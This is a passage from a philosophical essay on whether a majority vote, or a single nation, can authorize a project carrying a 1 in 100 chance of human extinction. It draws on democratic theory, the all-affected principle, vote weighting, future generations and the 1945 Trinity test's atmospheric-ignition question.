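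Longer lives and greater wealth seem more like the wallet than the rescue. It is not wrong to refuse a 1 in 100 risk of death, however large the benefit to oneself. People are seldom morally required to take such a risk even to save others. A living kidney donor's chance of dying from the operation is well under 1 in 1,000, yet almost nobody thinks people with two healthy kidneys act wrongly by keeping both.

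Estlund could answer that this is the wrong refusal to consider, because his argument is about rejecting the democratic procedure, not disliking one of its results. A taxpayer with good reason to dislike a tax may still be wrong to reject the system that imposed it. But someone who refuses can accept majority authority over everything except projects that might kill everyone. Her refusal then leaves the courts, the taxes and the army working, and it is difficult to say which urgent need she has neglected.

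That would change if the project were a defence against something worse. If a comet had a 1 in 20 chance of killing everyone and the project would stop it, letting nobody decide would leave the most urgent need unmet. Many people already accept conscription in a defensive war, although it forces unwilling soldiers to run risks that may be greater than 1 in 100. So normative consent might give a majority authority over a project that protects people from extinction, but not over one that makes them rich.

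Even a wrongful refusal can sometimes protect the person who makes it. In 1978 Robert McFall, who was dying of a bone marrow disease, asked a Pennsylvania court to order his cousin David Shimp to donate marrow. The judge called Shimp's refusal morally indefensible but would not order the procedure. Like the marrow operation, the project does something to the people who refuse, whereas Estlund's flight attendant only tells a passenger what to do. The comparison with Shimp is imperfect because his refusal didn't prevent anyone else from donating, while a refuser who stops the project stops it for everyone.

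### Whether majorities get better results

The instrumental defence of democracy holds that people ought to accept the procedure that tends to produce the best decisions. Since democracies have a better record than their rivals, people ought to accept what democracies decide. This argument needs no theory of respect or consent. The record is fairly good, and Špecián notes in *Democracy and Anthropic Risk* that liberal democracies do better than autocracies on peace, prosperity and the protection of basic rights.

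In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons doubt that this success extends to existential risk. They use Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose a society without knowing, among other things, which generation they belong to. Nobody in that position would want earlier generations to have followed principles that made extinction more likely. But most existential risks are distant, individually improbable and technically complex, and Porter and Gibbons argue that democracies are bad at such problems for three reasons. Voters have little incentive to inform themselves, because one vote changes almost nothing. They have just as little incentive to reason carefully, and their friends may punish them for changing their minds. And politicians who want to be re-elected prefer policies that bring visible benefits soon and place the burdens on people who cannot yet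 vote.

They compare choosing democracy to betting on a colt with three legs in casts. The other horses may be in worse shape, but someone who has not seen them has reason to doubt that the colt will win. They would therefore permit experiments with some non-democratic systems that keep the other basic liberties, such as giving better-informed citizens more influence or choosing legislators by lottery. They do not claim to know that another system would do better. They think existential risk gives us a significant reason against requiring democracy, but that other considerations might outweigh it.

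Their evidence has to be mostly indirect, because nobody can compare how political systems have performed in extinctions. They cite the poor response of democracies to COVID-19, but they also say that most existing non-democracies would have been terribly unprepared for a much deadlier pandemic. The 60 per cent case also differs from the risks they emphasize, because its voters know about the danger and are creating it themselves. Short-termism is still a worry, since a politician can take credit for the new wealth before anything goes wrong.

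Špecián thinks democracy has much unused capacity for dealing with human-made risks. Useful knowledge is spread among millions of people, and an inclusive system can draw on more of it than a small ruling group can. He remarks that democracy's critics struggle to name an attractive existing alternative. He concedes much of what Porter and Gibbons say about irrationality. People tend to believe information that confirms their views, and they often use political statements to show loyalty to their group. He proposes reforming how democracies make decisions.

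Quadratic voting, one of the reforms he discusses, could let the refusers stop the project if they cared enough about it. Each citizen gets a budget of credits to spend across many issues, and the number of votes she casts on an issue is the square root of the credits she spends on it. If every yes voter in the 60 per cent case spent one credit, the 136 million no voters would win by spending a little more than 2.25 credits each. But Špecián admits that most such reforms exist only on paper, and he proposes trying them first in online worlds, where failures would be survivable.

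Neither side of this debate offers the refusers much protection. If Porter and Gibbons are right, the majority loses one of its claims to rule, but a committee of experts might be able to make that claim instead and approve the same project without asking the public. If Špecián is right, a reformed democracy should make better decisions about existential risks on the whole. Better decisions on the whole give people a reason to accept bad ones about budgets and building codes, because they gain more from the good ones. But as Hansson said of nuclear war, no number of other decisions could make up for an extinction.

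### Losing a vote that nobody can reverse

A party that loses an election usually goes home and starts preparing for the next one. It accepts the winners' laws partly because it may win next time and repeal them. Extinction would remove the next time, and some critics of majority rule have concluded that the losers then have no reason to accept the result. The argument has four steps:

1. One reason for losers to accept majority decisions is that the decisions are provisional: the losers can win later and undo them.
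2. After an extinction there would be no later vote and nobody to undo anything.
3. So when a majority decides to risk extinction, the losers lack this reason to accept the decision.
4. Unless some other reason is strong enough by itself, the decision does not bind them.

The argument was prominent in West Germany in the early 1980s, during the protests against nuclear power and new American missiles. Bernd Guggenberger and Claus Offe (1983) published a version of it in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* four days after the Bundestag voted to accept the missiles. Their essay was also the introduction to a book they edited, *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* (1984).

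They say that majority decisions can unite people who disagree because the decisions are limited in time and subject, and always open to revision. Winning a vote does not entitle the majority to do whatever it likes indefinitely, and nobody, they write, may "change the world" with 51 per cent of the vote. They also think that a majority's right to rule depends on a prior sense of belonging together, which the majority can destroy. When the state's own actions call its guarantee of survival into question, they argue, the people affected are back in something like Hobbes's state of nature, and the size of the majority no longer makes the decision legitimate.

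This rule is too broad to use in practice. Guggenberger and Offe apply it whenever a minority believes that a decision affects its fundamental interests, which they say include happiness as well as survival. Almost any group could meet that test, including drivers who object to the speed limit. A narrower rule would apply only when a project actually carries a chance of extinction, and it would still cover the 60 per cent case.

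Zippelius quotes their test and rejects it. He argues that people rarely start civil wars over minor questions, so a society most needs an orderly and binding procedure for the questions its members think their existence depends on. If the majority may not settle those, a minority that claims to know better will settle them, and other groups can make the same claim. He thinks this leads either to a war of faiths or to rule by whichever group manages to impose its faith.

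This reply was strong in the missile debate. Supporters of the missiles believed that refusing them would make war more likely, so both sides could say that their survival was at stake, and a veto for the protesters would have exposed everyone else to the danger that the supporters feared. The reply is weaker in the 60 per cent case, where only one option carries a chance of extinction. A minority that can block the project does not rule the country, because it cannot raise taxes, pass laws or start a project of its own. Zippelius himself relies on revision elsewhere in his essay, where he describes democracy as trial and error and says that minorities find majority decisions easier to accept because they can criticize them and try to change them. So he agrees with the first step of the argument, although he resists the conclusion.

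Critics of the argument can also point out that ordinary laws have irreversible effects. A later parliament can close a dam or end a war, but it cannot restore the village under the reservoir or revive the soldiers who died. If irreversible effects invalidated a decision, majorities could decide very little.

The usual answer is that the villagers can still vote. They can demand compensation, remove the government and prevent the next dam, whereas extinction would destroy the losing side along with every means of redress. This reversibility argument explains why the minority as a group has a special complaint about extinction. But for an individual who refuses, dying in the catastrophe is no more final than dying in a war she opposed, since she can't vote again after either. To show that the state may not risk her own life, she needs a different argument, and that argument might apply to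 wars as well.

Refusing a technology can be irreversible too. About 60 million people die in the world each year. If the project would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a 14-year delay would result in about 84 million deaths that it would have prevented, slightly more than the 82 million deaths expected from the project. A later vote could not bring back the people who died waiting, some of whom would have voted yes.

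Given this objection, the case for refusing cannot rest on the idea that waiting is harmless. But there is still an asymmetry, because supporters who lose a vote can try again next year, perhaps with a safer design, while a catastrophe would leave nobody to try anything. The asymmetry disappears if the opportunity will not come back, or if the country needs the project to stop a comet, because then a no vote might also be the last vote.

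Finally, the government might say that its decision is provisional, since a new majority can shut the project down. How good this answer is depends on when the danger arises. If the whole 1 in 100 risk comes on the day the engineers switch the project on, a later vote cannot reduce it, because the project will already have done its damage or turned out to be safe. If the danger builds up over 50 years, a vote after five years could avoid most of it. A majority that wants the losers to accept its decision on the usual democratic ground that it can be reversed should therefore prefer a project it can stop, and should hold the next vote while most of the risk is still to come.

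## Who must have a say when everyone could die

In 1959 Switzerland held a referendum on whether to let women vote in national elections. Only men could take part, and about two-thirds of those who voted said no. Even an honest count could not show that men were entitled to decide without women, because that was the point in dispute. Swiss women gained the national vote in 1971, after another referendum in which only men voted.

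Political philosophers call this difficulty the boundary problem. As David Miller explains in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, edited by Paul Bowman (2022), a democracy needs a rule about who may vote before it can hold its first vote. If people choose that rule by voting, someone must first decide who may vote on it, and so on without end.

In the 60 per cent case, the country's electoral law gives all 340 million of its people a vote, but that doesn't establish that the other 7.86 billion have no claim to one. If the country asked only its own voters whether to include everyone else, it would be doing what the Swiss men did. If it asked the whole world, it would be assuming that everyone else was already entitled to vote.

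Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that democratic theory therefore cannot determine who belongs in the electorate. Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* (2007), reports a good reply by Gustaf Arrhenius. A theory of democracy can describe an ideal electorate, and we can then judge real electorates by how close they come to it, however they originated. We don't need a vote to say that the Swiss electorate of 1959 was wrongly drawn. That judgment still needs an argument, and the two main candidates are the all-affected principle and the all-subjected principle.

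### What touches all

*The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice* (Warren, 2017) traces the all-affected principle to a maxim of Roman private law in the sixth-century Code of Justinian: what touches all must be approved by all. Taken literally, the maxim requires unanimity, so anyone could veto the project by refusing. Under the weaker modern principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, but they can still be outvoted. A world referendum that approved the project by 51 per cent would satisfy the modern principle but not the Roman maxim.

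In 1970, Robert Dahl gave the modern principle its best-known formulation, that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) describes how quickly he began to worry about it. He called it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. But he recalled a friend in Latin America who said, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because American politics affected them so much. Dahl found the suggestion troubling but told readers not to dismiss it as absurd.

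Robert Goodin took it further in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) by asking what it means to be affected. If a decision affects only the people whose lives it actually changes, nobody can know who should vote until the vote is over, because what changes depends on who wins. Suppose 60 per cent of the country favours the project and 70 per cent of everyone else opposes it. If only the country votes, the project goes ahead and endangers people abroad, so they should have voted too. If the whole world votes, the project fails and life abroad continues as before, so people abroad were not affected and should not have voted.

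Goodin concluded that the principle must cover everyone a decision might possibly affect, given every option that could have come up and every way it could have turned out. That leads towards giving everyone in the world a vote, at least through representatives, on almost everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this is the only coherent reading but argues that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of drawing boundaries between electorates.

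A compromise that included only the people whom a decision will probably affect would ignore the risk of death, because the project will probably kill nobody. If "probably" means a probability of at least one half, the farmer in Peru would have no vote on a 1 in 100 chance of her death, though she might have one on a decision likely to change the price of her country's exports.

Goodin's conclusion seems to go too far for most decisions. Hardly anyone thinks that people in Lima should help set the opening hours of a library in Oslo. But a project that might kill everyone affects everyone, and we can see this without tracing remote effects. Someone who rejects a world vote on library hours can therefore still support one on such a project.

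If the vote included everyone in the world, the country's own people would be about 4 per cent of the electorate. To win a majority of all 8.2 billion people, the project would need its 204 million supporters at home and about 3.9 billion more abroad, just under half of everyone outside the country.

### Votes and other kinds of influence

People can have a say without voting. Fung and Gray also count speaking in a public council, joining a protest or having a union that bargains on one's behalf. They mention a weaker kind of influence too, in which the law requires decision-makers to review how their choices affect outsiders. If the government translated its safety report into Spanish, held a hearing in Lima and published a reply to every objection, the farmer would have some influence over the decision, although she could not vote against it.

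Miller thinks that affected people are often entitled only to have their interests considered impartially. A hiring committee's choice may matter enormously to the applicants, but they should not sit on the committee. The same goes for workers whose firms are bidding for a government contract.

The comparison is less convincing when the decision could kill everyone. We trust a hiring committee partly because its members do not want the job themselves, but nobody on Earth could judge the project from outside. Applicants also have no claim to the job before the committee chooses, whereas the farmer already has a claim to her life. Fair consideration might lead the government to change its plans, and a review that could stop the project would be valuable to her. A review that could only advise would leave her dependent on the goodwill of people she cannot remove from office. Anna Stilz points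 out in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* that a benevolent monarch can also consider his subjects' interests and listen to their pleas without making his rule democratic.

### Whether some votes should count for more

Angell and Huseby (2020) argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* that if people should have a say in a decision because it affects them, those it affects more should have a larger say. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who favours it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, and each person loses the vote she cares about most. If votes are weighted in proportion to each voter's stake, all three proposals pass. They think this weighting gives people more control over their own lives, which they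 take to be the point of giving affected people a vote.

Angell and Huseby reject two rival schemes. Goodin and Tanasoca would give each person the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them, so someone who refuses the risk out of fear could use most of theirs on the project. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give extra weight to people who have less than justice entitles them to, which would probably favour the farmer over a prosperous voter in the country running the project. Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about what justice requires, and that this second scheme settles the question before anyone has voted on it.

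Weighting votes by what each voter stands to lose can change the result even when everyone could die, because some people have more life left than others. If weight follows the expected years of life lost, a 1 in 100 risk means a loss of 0.6 years for a person with 60 years left and 0.15 years for a person with 15 years left, so the younger person's vote counts four times as much. Suppose 60 people with 15 years left vote yes to a project and 40 people with 60 years left vote no. The project wins by 60 to 40 if the votes are equal, but loses by 2,400 to 900 if we multiply each vote by the voter's remaining years.

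Some people find the weighted result fairer. The young would live with the consequences for longer, and under equal voting they could lose most of their lives to a choice made by people near the end of theirs. In Bowman's collection, Axel Gosseries compares this with how some countries give less electoral weight to citizens living abroad, perhaps because the government's decisions will affect them less. Those decisions will also soon stop affecting old people.

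Gosseries is not persuaded in the end. Old people may take a reduced vote as a sign that they are worth less, and many already feel excluded. He also notes that women and members of socially advantaged racial groups tend to live longer, so by the same reasoning they would get extra votes. In medicine, an 80-year-old's refusal of an operation binds the surgeon as firmly as a 20-year-old's, although the younger patient may have more to lose. If people want a vote on the project to substitute for that power to refuse, equal votes seem closer to it.

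Even people who favour weighting have to decide what counts as a stake. Suppose that, if the project goes well, everyone gains 30 more years of life. The answer then depends on how we measure what each person has at stake:

| Measure of the stake | 60 years left | 15 years left | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years lost in a catastrophe | 60 | 15 | 4 to 1 |
| Gap between the best and worst outcomes | 90 | 45 | 2 to 1 |
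| Change in expected years of life | 29.1 | 29.55 | almost equal |

Tännsjö suggests something like the second measure. On the third, which counts the hoped-for benefits as well as the danger, the older person has very slightly more at stake. Whoever chooses the measure could therefore decide the result, and that choice would need its own authorization. I think this is a strong practical reason for equal votes, even if proportional ones are fairer in principle.

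### The woman and her suitors

Robert Nozick thought that being affected by a decision often gives people no claim to a say in it. In an example that Stilz quotes, four men propose to the same woman. Her answer will change their lives, and perhaps the lives of other women who hope to marry them, but the choice is hers, and nobody would suggest that she and the four men vote on it. Stilz makes the same point about organizations. Harvard's rejection of 35,315 applicants in 2016 surely mattered to them, but it did not entitle them to help run its admissions.

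So we have to ask whose decision it is before we ask whom it affects. This is a serious objection to the all-affected principle as a general rule, but it does little to support the country's case in the 60 per cent example. The refusers could lose their lives, which surely belong to them, while the rejected suitors lose a marriage to which they had no right. The refusers are therefore closest to the woman's position, and the government resembles a suitor who proposes to settle the matter by a vote.

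That should also trouble people who want a worldwide vote on the project. If a majority should not decide the woman's marriage, it is hard to see why a larger majority should decide whether to risk killing her. But the comparison has the same limit as the one with Shimp's bone marrow, because her refusal of a marriage does not decide for anybody else.

Joseph Carens points out in *Membership within and beyond Borders* (2024) that when Nozick published the example in the 1970s, a woman could not legally marry another woman. Democratic legislation and public opinion already limited her supposedly private choice. The limits of rights are not self-evident, and collective decisions often help to set them, so someone who says that the project is "not yours to vote on" still has to explain why.

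### What self-determination permits

Stilz thinks groups, like individuals, have some decisions that are theirs alone. If the Navajo Nation were deciding whether to teach its children in Navajo or only in English, textbook sellers and English teachers elsewhere would have a stake in the outcome, but she thinks it would be wrong to give them a vote. The country in the 60 per cent case might say that its research policy is such a decision.

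She would reject this defence, however, because she thinks self-determination is limited by justice, which includes a duty not to impose significant harm on outsiders. A textbook seller may lose some sales because of a language policy, whereas the project has a 1 in 100 chance of killing him. Her argument therefore raises doubts about whether a world vote would be the right remedy, but it doesn't show that the country may go ahead.

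One of these doubts is about protection, since affected people can gain a vote and still get nothing from it. Stilz imagines that factories in Peru pollute Bolivia, and that both countries vote on whether to stop it. If the 30 million Peruvians care mainly about jobs, they can outvote the 10 million Bolivians, who would have been better off with an international commission that had to consider their interests.

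That problem is smaller for an existential risk, because nobody who votes for the project can escape the catastrophe, whereas the Peruvian voters can pass the harm on to somebody else. The numbers differ too, since the newcomers in a world vote would outnumber the country's own people by about 23 to 1, and including them could easily change the result. Still, people who expected great benefits could outvote people who expected none and force them to share the danger.

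Stilz also doubts that having a vote gives you control. If a large group of friends votes on what you will eat at a restaurant, having one of the votes doesn't make you more autonomous, whereas ordering for yourself would. With the project, as with the housemates' water tank, nobody can choose separately, so we might need a collective decision anyway. But that doesn't give the farmer control over her life, because her share in the decision is one in 8.2 billion.

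In Stilz's view, people who lose a vote can still be self-determining if they value the common enterprise and endorse how it makes decisions. She often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but she would rather accept their joint decision than have the dean overrule it, even in her favour. Many citizens feel something like this about their country, but few people feel it about humanity as a whole, which has no parliament and has never held an election.

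She also imagines that in 1945 the United States had annexed the part of Germany it occupied, through a referendum in which Germans and Americans had equal votes. The Americans would have won easily, and the Germans would have had no good reason to accept the result. The example shows that giving people a vote does not by itself entitle the other voters to bind them. So if the farmer were outvoted in a world referendum, she could no longer complain that nobody had asked her, but she could still complain that nobody was entitled to overrule her.

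### Being subject to a decision

The all-subjected principle gives a say to the people a decision binds or coerces, rather than to everyone it affects. Miller finds it more plausible, at least for deciding who should take part in an existing government. Governments shape their subjects' lives through many laws backed by force, and a vote gives people some protection against domination. The principle explains why it was wrong to deny Swiss women the vote when they had to obey laws made without them, and it does so without giving the vote to everyone who might be affected by a foreign tariff.

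Applied literally, the all-subjected principle would exclude most of the people the project might kill, because the country gives orders only to its own citizens. But the country could make sabotaging the project a crime anywhere in the world. Goodin observed in 2016 that states already have such laws against terrorism and drug trafficking, and he argued that the all-subjected principle would therefore expand the electorate enormously too. By his argument, the farmer might then deserve a vote. Miller would reply that a law she will never have occasion to break does not really subject her to anything.

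Both readings give strange results. Goodin's gives the farmer a claim to vote when the country forbids her to interfere with the project, but not when it exposes her to a 1 in 100 chance of death. Miller's may give her no claim in either case. But Miller justifies the principle by saying that a government's power can close off the options from which people make their lives, and killing someone closes off all of them. If that reason matters, it is hard to exclude the farmer merely because the government would endanger her without giving her orders.

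Miller might prefer a different solution, since he says we should ask which decisions a body may make as well as who belongs to it. He thinks states that try to police the whole world should usually stop, rather than give the whole world a vote. Perhaps one country should not decide about such a project at all, however many people it consults.

### Children

In the 60 per cent case, infants can vote, which no country allows. About 2.4 billion people, or nearly 30 per cent of humanity, are under 18. They would die along with everyone else, and on average they have the most years to lose.

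Children are usually excluded on the grounds that they do not yet understand politics well enough. Gosseries says age is only a rough guide to this, and some philosophers would lower the voting age. A well-informed 15-year-old can certainly understand a 1 in 100 chance of death, but no reform will let a baby form an opinion about it. Carens remarks that because infants are not agents, the all-affected principle does not seem to apply to them directly, at least not in the way it applies to adults.

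The danger to children matters, so somebody has to speak for them. One proposal is to give parents an extra vote for each child. A mother of two would cast three votes on the project, which would increase the influence of families, but she would probably cast all three the same way. If she wants the project for her own reasons, her children's votes will also count in favor, even if a more impartial guardian would have voted against it.

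Parents may accept only some medical risks for their children. They can agree to a dangerous heart operation if the child needs it, but when a study offers a healthy child no benefit, research rules generally let them enrol her only if the risk is small. The project falls between the two, because a child might gain decades of life from it. But a healthy ten-year-old does not urgently need a longer life, and she could decide for herself in eight years. So a parent's yes vote carries less authority over the child's life than over the parent's own, particularly if the project can wait.

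### People who do not exist yet

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. Tännsjö considers an argument against the all-affected principle, which says that everyone affected by a decision should take part in making it. According to the argument, our decisions affect future people, so the principle requires us to include people who cannot possibly vote.

He replies that major political decisions do not affect people in the distant future. Different policies lead people to meet different partners and conceive children at different times, so after a few generations each policy results in an entirely different population. Those people cannot say that we made them worse off, because they would never have existed had we chosen otherwise. If we choose an option that leads to human extinction, nobody will exist to object.

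His argument leaves out some people who are not yet born. A baby conceived a month before the referendum will probably be born whichever way it goes, so her claim is much like that of a living child. If the danger continues for 50 years, each decision to keep the project running affects everyone alive at the time, including people born after the first vote, who may even owe their existence to it. They should have a say in whether to continue.

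Tännsjö thinks it can be wrong to act in ways that are worse for nobody in particular, such as disposing of nuclear waste carelessly, so he does not conclude that we may ignore the more distant future. In his view, when we vote to settle a conflict of interests, everyone involved can in principle have a vote. But when we decide about the far future, we need to find the morally right answer, so he turns to what he calls an epistemic model of democracy, in which voting is a way to find that answer. For future people, then, a vote could only be evidence that the project is justified, not permission from them.

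Others, including Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren and later Andrew Dobson, proposed reserving seats in parliament for representatives of future people. Tännsjö objects that future people could never hold these representatives to account. This is a fair objection to calling the arrangement representation in the ordinary sense, but a baby can't hold a court-appointed lawyer to account either, and courts still find such lawyers useful.

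Arrhenius, in Bowman's collection, imagines the ideal version, in which every possible future person has a "guardian angel" who votes for whichever option is best for that person, with a weight equal to how much better it is. If being born can be better for someone than never existing, and a person who is never born counts as having zero wellbeing, then option A beats option B exactly when the sum of everyone's wellbeing is greater under A. The election therefore selects the same option as total utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the largest sum of wellbeing.

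Suppose that 100 billion people would live after us if humanity survived. Their angels would outnumber everyone now alive by about 12 to 1. If this were the only chance to run the project, and its success would not change the number of future people, these angels would accept a 1 in 100 chance that none of those people would live in return for making each of their lives just over 1 per cent better. But if a safe version would be ready in 20 years, almost all the angels would vote to wait. The delay would harm people alive now, but people born later could have the same benefits without the gamble.

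Many philosophers deny that never existing can be worse for anyone. On their view, people who will exist under only one of the options have nothing at stake, so their angels are indifferent and the living decide almost everything. Whether the angels control the election or abstain therefore depends on a disputed question in metaphysics. That makes the scheme useful for thinking about what we owe to the future, but I would not want a real parliament to use it.

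### If every adult agreed

Suppose all 5.8 billion adults in the world understand the risk and vote yes. None of them refuses, so the complaints behind most of the earlier problems disappear.

A unanimous yes vote by these adults counts as individual consent if a single no would have stopped the project. It does not count under simple majority rule, because one person's refusal would not have protected her.

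Agreement can also come from desperation. Carens argues that democratic states should not admit temporary workers on terms that deny them basic rights, even if the workers accept those terms, because desperate people will agree to almost anything. If many people were starving, the world might vote unanimously for a dangerous project that promised wealth. That vote would be a weaker reason to run the project than to ask whether there was a safer way to feed people.

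Even if none of the adults is desperate, they can waive only their own complaints. The 2.4 billion children have not agreed, and their parents probably cannot accept this risk for them unless the project protects the children from something worse. Ending human history might also be wrong for reasons other than anybody's complaint, as Tännsjö's view allows. The adults' unanimity would be some evidence about that, but they could all be mistaken.

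## Whether one nation can authorize a risk to all humanity

No government has ever held a vote of every adult on Earth. The country in the 60 per cent case holds a vote only among its own people, who make up about 4 per cent of humanity. Of the 82 million expected deaths, 78.6 million (about 96 per cent) would be abroad. Each yes voter accepts the risk for herself and imposes it on 39 other people, 38 or 39 of whom are foreigners.

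A more convincing win at home would hardly change this. Even if all 340 million had voted yes, 96 per cent of the expected deaths would still fall on people whom nobody had asked. The argument against the country can be put as follows:

1. By agreeing to a risk, a person gives up only her own complaint about it.
2. Respect and equality can bind people who did not agree, but only if they had an equal say.
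3. People in other countries neither agreed nor had a say.
4. So a domestic vote can at most settle the complaints of those who could take part in it, and the country needs some other justification for endangering everyone else.

The second step applies to Waldron's and Christiano's defences of majority rule, which both start from equal votes. It applies less clearly to Estlund's, because it might be wrong for a foreigner to refuse help in an emergency whether or not she had a vote. But his argument requires an urgent task, and making people richer is not urgent.

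A government could try to justify the risk by citing a threat from a rival, its concern for humanity, the benefits it will share, or the fact that nobody else can decide. These are serious arguments, but any that succeeds would equally justify a dictator in running the same project without a vote, so none of them shows that the vote authorized the risk.

### A rival who would act anyway

Suppose a second country is preparing its own version of the project, with worse engineering and a 1 in 20 chance of killing everyone, but will give up if the first country finishes first. The first country then reduces the danger to the farmer in Peru by going ahead, and she might be glad that it did.

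The historian Michael Bess thinks most attempts to control dangerous technologies have failed because of this kind of reasoning. In *Planet in Peril* (2022), he describes the recurring argument that if we don't build these things, someone else will build them first and we will be at their mercy. This is sometimes true, so we have to ask when it would justify the project.

Suppose one nation's project carries a 1 per cent existential risk and its rival's carries 5 per cent. Whether going first is safer than waiting depends on how likely the rival is to go ahead if the nation waits. If that likelihood is 1 in 10, waiting exposes humanity to a risk of 0.5 per cent, half the risk of going first. Going first is safer only if the likelihood is above 20 per cent, assuming that going first would certainly stop the rival. If there is only an even chance that the rival would stop, the threshold rises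 to 40 per cent. If the rival goes ahead regardless, the two projects together carry a risk of nearly 6 per cent.

Governments are poor judges of what a rival would do if left alone, partly because each side treats the other's preparations as evidence of its intentions. One country can cite its rival's laboratory to justify building its own, and the rival can then use the same argument. Both governments could be sincere and still be wrong about each other.

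Calling this self-defence is also misleading. I may fight back against an attacker, but I may not usually protect myself by endangering bystanders like the farmer, who has attacked nobody. The better argument is that the project is the lesser evil for the bystanders too. That argument can succeed, but the government would have to show that it had tried to stop the race, for example by offering the rival an agreement that neither would build anything.

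### Deciding for other people's good

The Israeli legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argued in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013) that states should regard themselves as trustees for everyone, because their decisions affect so many people who cannot vote in their elections. He uses the idea to add to a state's duties, not to give it authority to decide on humanity's behalf. A trustee state has to take foreigners' interests into account and give them a hearing, which the country in the 60 per cent case has not done.

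Ordinary trustees also follow rules that this country would break. They may not normally profit from their position, whereas the country would receive the new wealth first and decide how much to pass on. Beneficiaries can take a bad trustee to court. Few trustees may risk the entire estate on one bet, however good the odds.

Carol Gould raises a different objection to trusteeship in *The All-Affected Principle and Labor Rights* (2024), arguing that decision-makers may not simply imagine how distant people will fare. She holds that people have a right to democratic input whenever a decision could seriously affect their ability to enjoy their basic human rights. Sometimes a hearing is enough, but she thinks outsiders need full rights to take part or be represented when they can expect to be affected more than the decision-makers. The farmer stands to lose as much as a citizen does, so Gould's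 principle should give her more than a hearing.

The country may promise to share the benefits. If the farmer will also live 30 years longer, she has a reason to agree, and many people like her would. But she still has to give her consent, just as a patient does before an operation she has good reason to want. The farmer also cannot enforce the promise once the project has succeeded and the country no longer needs anything from her.

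The country might try to pay foreigners in advance for bearing the risk. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it assesses safety rules. At that rate, compensation for a 1 in 100 risk of death would be $130,000 per person, and paying 7.86 billion foreigners would cost about $1,000 trillion, roughly nine times what the world produces in a year. Many people in poor countries would accept much less, but that is an uncomfortable argument for the project. Others would want more, since the official figure is based on very small risks and people usually demand disproportionately more to accept large ones.

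The country's last argument is that someone has to decide, and no institution exists that could decide for everyone. The philosopher Eerik Lagerspetz shows in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* why this does not make the state the natural second choice. If the whole affected group cannot make a decision, the right to make it does not pass to the next largest organized group, because whatever made the decision unsuitable for the whole group may also make it unsuitable for the smaller one. Similarly, if nobody can sell a house because its owner is missing, the neighbours don't gain the right to sell it just because they are the best organized group available.

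When no one has the authority to permit a risk, usually nobody may impose it. The exception is an emergency like the comet, when few people would want the only country with rockets to wait for a world government.

### Trinity, 1945

Governments have sometimes acted without waiting for an emergency or for permission. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, Wiescher and Langanke (2024) describe the concern that the bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would heat more air and spread the reaction. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to his colleague Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe made the first estimates and found a chain reaction extremely unlikely.

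The full written analysis, by Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, dates from 1946, the year after the test. They compared the energy that fusion would add to the hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately assumed a high rate. Even then, the air always lost more energy than it gained, so the fire would go out. But *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that they also mentioned a "distant probability" that burning might spread in some more complicated way, and that they thought further work highly desirable because there was so little experimental evidence.

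Accounts differ on how sure the people who ran the test were that it would not ignite the atmosphere. Bethe later said he was completely certain. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023), Philip Ball cites a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, which said Compton would go ahead only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit would have allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. Bethe called the story nonsense and said ignition was impossible, not just improbable. Wiescher and Langanke are more cautious, because the scientists could not strictly rule out ignition without measurements. The night before the test, Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would burn. Bess quotes James Conant, one of the project's overseers, who saw the enormous flash and thought for an instant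 that the atmosphere had ignited.

The presidents played a small part in the decision to test the atomic bomb. For *The President and the Atomic Bomb*, Anders (1988) searched the office files of General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, to find out who had approved the test. In August 1944 Groves wrote in a progress report that it would "probably be desirable to make a full scale test explosion", because the new design departed so far from known practice. Franklin Roosevelt approved the report on 30 December, in a meeting of little more than half an hour that also covered a leak of secrets to France, ore reserves, Soviet spying and the use of the bomb in combat. Anders thinks it unlikely that they even discussed the test. Harry Truman heard about the project in April 1945, and Groves later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference".

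Almost nobody outside the project knew about the Trinity test. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How They Built the Bomb*, officials had prepared a false announcement that an ammunition dump had exploded. The National Security Archive adds that the planners overlooked people who lived close enough to be at risk from fallout, including a couple and their grandson. Under an agreement signed at Quebec in 1943, the United States needed Britain's consent to use the bomb on a third country, and Britain consented to its use against Japan in July 1945. The agreement gave nobody a say over whether to run whatever risk there was of igniting the atmosphere.

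Bunk's *How do you end up nervously joking about maybe ending the world?* gives the race with Germany as the main reason the scientists went ahead. But Germany had surrendered by the day of the test. The war with Japan continued, but the rival who might have built the bomb first was gone, and the project did not stop to reconsider.

If Bethe was right, Trinity imposed no existential risk, and it is a poor precedent for a government that knows its risk is 1 in 100. It is a better example of how such a judgement gets made. The people building the bomb decided that the danger was negligible, and secrecy prevented outsiders from checking their work. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a new accelerator to measure the fusion rates and found them lower than Teller's group had assumed. Even then, Wiescher and Langanke report, security rules prevented anyone from telling the experimenters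 directly why the measurements were wanted.

### Nuclear deterrence

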